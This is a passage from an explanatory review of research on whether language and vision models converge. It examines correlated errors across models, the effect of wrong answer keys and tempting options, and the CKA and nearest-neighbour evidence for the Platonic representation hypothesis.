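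$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

Here c_obs is the probability that the models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. The terms p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the first and second models give to the correct option, and m is the number of options. Suppose two models are always certain of their answers and are right on 80% of four-option questions. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 65.3% of the questions. If these two agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.147 divided by 0.347, or 0.42.

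Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on two sets of difficult questions, and within the individual subjects in each set.

Developers have since replaced most of these models, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested six frontier models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, as judges that choose the better of two responses. They averaged 89% accuracy on a test called RewardBench. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.42 when the judges came from different companies and 0.40 when both were Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge.

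On a second test, about the safety of responses, the frontier judges' accuracy fell to 68% and they largely lost their advantage over the open-weight judges. Their error correlation was still 0.41, so frontier models can share errors even on a test where their accuracy isn't high. The paper doesn't identify the cause of the shared errors.

### How wrong answer keys create shared errors

If an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to make the same mistake. This happens more often with stronger models because they give more right answers.

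A hypothetical test has 1,000 four-option questions, and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. Two models each pick the truly correct option with probability a, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. On a question where the key is correct, both models are wrong with probability (1 − a)², and in a third of those cases they pick the same wrong option.

On a question with a wrong key, a model is marked right only if it happens to pick the wrong option named in the key, which has a probability of (1 − a)/3. It is therefore marked wrong with probability (2 + a)/3. Two models give the same answer and are both marked wrong if both know the truth, with probability a², or if both pick the same one of the other two wrong options, with probability 2(1 − a)²/9. The measured error agreement is

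$$\frac{950\,\frac{(1-a)^2}{3}+50\left(a^2+\frac{2(1-a)^2}{9}\right)}{950\,(1-a)^2+50\left(\frac{2+a}{3}\right)^2}$$

| True accuracy of both models | Both marked wrong, correct key | Both marked wrong, wrong key | Measured error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 237.5 questions | 34.7 questions | 0.35 |
| 70% | 85.5 | 40.5 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 38.0 | 43.6 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 46.7 | 0.78 |

The two models are unconnected at every level of accuracy, yet their measured error agreement more than doubles as accuracy rises. At 90% accuracy, most of the questions that both appear to miss are marked with a wrong answer in the answer key. Even if only ten of 1,000 answers in the key were wrong, error agreement would rise from 0.34 to 0.59.

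CAPA has the same problem, because it uses the answer key to calculate how often independent models would agree. In this example, CAPA would rise from 0.02 at 50% accuracy to 0.28 at 90%.

Wrong labels can also make judges look correlated. Suppose 5% of the labels on a two-option test are wrong and two independent judges each have a true accuracy of 94%. Their measured accuracy would be 90% and their error correlation 0.39, close to what the frontier judges showed on RewardBench. RewardBench may not have that many wrong labels, but researchers need to check the labels before attributing the correlation to the judges.

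### How often keys are wrong

A rate of 5% is realistic for some tests. The audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5%. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) had experts recheck labels that language models disagreed with, and found a considerable number of errors in every dataset it examined.

Both leaderboards used by Kim and colleagues draw on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports that errors from MMLU persist in MMLU-Pro, a harder version whose makers had tried to correct them. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared its corrections with an earlier expert review on 100 mathematics questions and found that one expert had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

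*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro and found seven questions on which at least 36 of the models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. On six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

But these were exceptional cases. On the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what chance would give, to 100%. Bradley writes that most of the answer keys are correct.

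His figures also limit how much wrong answer keys can explain. A typical pair of models both missed about 4,600 of the roughly 12,000 questions. If 5% of the keys were wrong and the two models gave the same answer on all 600 of those questions, those questions would account for 13% of their shared misses. If the models chose wrong answers at random on the rest, error agreement would be about 0.24. Kim and colleagues measured 0.42 on the same benchmark, though with different models, so wrong keys probably explain only part of the shared errors of models at that level.

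Wrong answer keys could explain much more of the shared error among models that get 90% right than among weaker models. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 and the Claude models usually repeated their shared wrong answers when asked the same question several times. Either a common misconception or a wrong key would produce such consistent errors, and Ding lists flawed questions as a possible cause.

Researchers can't solve this problem by using a strong model's answers as the answer key. Kim and colleagues tried this, and the method overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because errors they shared with the strong model counted as correct.

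### Tempting options

Stronger models could share more errors because they rule out absurd answers. Suppose a weak model guesses at random among three wrong options, while a strong model rules out one as absurd and guesses between the other two. The chance that two models pick the same wrong option is 1/3 for weak models and 1/2 for strong ones, even if no two models were trained on the same text. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth and that more accurate models may choose them more often.

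Stronger models also answer most ordinary questions correctly, so the misleading questions make up more of their errors. Suppose half the questions on a test are ordinary, with error agreement of 0.33, and half are misleading, with error agreement of 0.66. If weak models miss 50% of both kinds, their overall error agreement is 0.50. If strong models miss 5% of the ordinary questions and 40% of the misleading ones, their overall error agreement is 0.65, even though they choose wrong answers in the same way as weak models.

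A model can even favor an option without seeing the question. Bradley gave GPT-4o one problem 1,200 times, and it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he asked it to pick from the list of answers without the question, it still strongly preferred that one.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for tempting wrong options by estimating how often two wrong answers to a question match among the other models. If they match 70% of the time, two models that give the same wrong answer on 70% of the questions they both miss are no more similar than expected. This correction helps identify unusually similar pairs, but it also removes agreement caused by misconceptions that every model learned from common text, so a low corrected score would not rule out shared data.

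A preference for certain answer letters is less likely to explain the trend, because it affects guesses and stronger models guess less often. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the letters, and it depended mostly on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

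### Copied answers and a common corpus

Some models may share errors because one was trained on another's output, or because both come from the same unannounced source. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

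Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to reduce the effect of copying, but this doesn't eliminate it, because one developer can train a model on answers from another's chatbot. The trend was also stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, which could be due to copied tuning examples or similar tuning methods.

A third possibility is that stronger models fit similar training text more closely, including any mistake that most documents repeat. The closer fit would then make them more accurate on most questions and lead them to make the same errors on others.

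Shared errors don't rule out the explanation that models agree because of the world. Models could also make the same errors by applying true regularities to cases where they don't hold, as they may have done with the built-in vowel in Wancho.

No published study separates these causes for current models. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason for the trend they reported. But their analysis was preliminary, and a question can be hard without having a tempting wrong answer.

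### The trend in images and text

The original evidence for convergence in representations compares language models with vision models, so it does not depend on an answer key. Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better had representations more like those of vision models, as measured by shared nearest neighbours, which supports the world explanation.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that stronger models are also larger, and that size can raise similarity scores by itself. One reason is width, the number of coordinates in each representation. For two unrelated sets of random numbers with n inputs and d independent coordinates each, CKA is approximately

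$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, the similarity score for two random representations is about 0.20 when each has 256 coordinates and 0.80 when each has 4,096. Real representations are less random, but the example shows how wider models can get higher scores even if they have learned nothing in common.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. A deeper model has more layers to compare, so its best match is more likely to be high by chance.

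Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images. For each shuffle, they repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They then rescaled the real score s using a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80. Both have a calibrated score of 0.25, so the apparent gain disappears.

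They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the 1,024 captioned images from the original study. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

Nearest neighbours are less affected by width because their chance level, about 1% in this test, depends only on the number of neighbours and inputs.

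Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and say it refines the Platonic one without refuting it.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks measures of similarity by how much they require two models to share. Matching neighbours is one of the weaker requirements. Suppose one model places three inputs at 0, 1 and 10, and another places them at 0, 1 and 100. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the third is much farther from the other two in the second model. The Platonic hypothesis is that models agree in the strongest sense, but the main evidence for it comes from matching neighbours.

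### Larger tests and newer models

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a sports car may be other vehicles of any kind, so two models can agree just by recognising vehicles. With a million pictures, a vision model may find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

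Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in the original collection, but only 0.8% among 15 million images and captions. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62%, so enlarging the collection doesn't always remove agreement.

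The lower figure is still far above chance. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours, agreement remained stable as the collection grew. In a collection of a million items, stronger language models still agreed more with the vision model on the nearest 1%, but no longer on the ten nearest neighbours.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The "local" similarity that remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration may also reflect only broad categories, because they used ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about the nearest 1%.

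The trend is also weaker among newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many released after the original study. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' alignment with vision less accurately than their average did. On two measures closer to predicting ordinary text, the trend partly continued. A model's alignment with vision may therefore depend more on how well it predicts text than on how well it reasons.

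A defender could reply that short captions leave out much of what a picture shows. When Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, alignment increased but levelled off at around 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of distances, agreement between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models.

Language models agreed closely with each other on the fine details within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across model families. But they were all given the same captions during the test, while the vision models were given the images, so this agreement doesn't show that the language models learned those details from common training text.

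The broad categories are better evidence for the world explanation, since image models and text models both learn them. But Koepke and colleagues note that we would also expect this from overlapping internet data.

### Are untrained models more alike?

If models become similar by learning about reality, they should be less similar before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found the opposite, using 800 reasoning problems to compare 14 language models with untrained versions that had random weights. The untrained versions had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. The untrained versions also shared more nearest neighbours, 59% against 44%.

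Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between trained models comes from their architecture, and that learning makes models less similar. They also found more similarity on problems that most models failed (a CKA of 0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with more similarity on the easier problems.

They suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text of hard problems and therefore process these problems in similar ways. Whatever the reason, models can have similar representations of a problem without understanding it.

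Some of the other comparisons are harder to interpret. For example, CKA was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906), but these groups contained different numbers of problems. CKA tends to be higher for smaller sets of inputs, so group size could explain part of the difference. Group size is unlikely to explain the difference in CKA between hard and easy problems, since there were 201 hard and 224 easy ones.

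*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) repeated the untrained comparison with Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5. CKA was again higher for the untrained versions, at about 0.81 compared with less than 0.02 after training. But the trained models shared 18% to 30% of their nearest neighbours, and the untrained ones only 5% to 6%. The paper attributes the opposite result from CKA to a few extremely large activations that dominate the measure in trained models.

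The two studies therefore disagree about nearest neighbours, possibly because they used different inputs. Usama and Chang used full exam problems, and two random networks can both place problems with the same words or format close together. Cárdenas Piepereit used pairs of related concepts with dissimilar wording, so there is no reason to expect random networks to place them close together. But that test covered only one pair of models and a small set of concepts, so it can't settle the disagreement.

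Shared wording is also a poor explanation for the trend in images and text, because a photograph shares no words with its caption. The results for untrained language models give good reason to distrust a high similarity score between two language models, but they don't explain why better language models agreed more with vision models on broad categories.

Similar representations may also have little effect on answers. In Usama and Chang's study, CKA, a measure of representational similarity, averaged 0.875 in the layers before the point where a model's internal activity predicts whether its answer will be correct, and 0.274 in the later layers. Growing similarity inside models therefore doesn't necessarily explain why stronger models make the same mistakes.

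### A defence based on shared attributes

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes that models represent each object as a combination of attributes, which would explain why they might share neighbours but not distances. A dog and a wolf share many attributes, such as being alive, furry and four-legged, so any model that represents these attributes will place the two close together. How far the dog is from a lorry depends on how much weight each attribute gets, which can vary between models.

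The researchers tested this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a representation into a small number of active features. These features often matched better between image and text models than the full representations did.

They also question whether the effect of width is only a statistical artefact, since a wider model has more room to keep different attributes apart and its representations may therefore be more accurate. This is a reasonable objection to explaining real models with random numbers. But Gröger and colleagues calibrated their scores by shuffling real representations, so their correction doesn't assume that representations behave like random numbers.

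The attribute theory still leaves open whether models learn the attributes from the world or from what people choose to mention.

The paper's results on word frequency raise the same difficulty. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones, and the differences between them appeared to be inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency. If so, a word that occurs four times as often would have half as much noise in its representation. More text would then make models more alike, whether or not the text was accurate.
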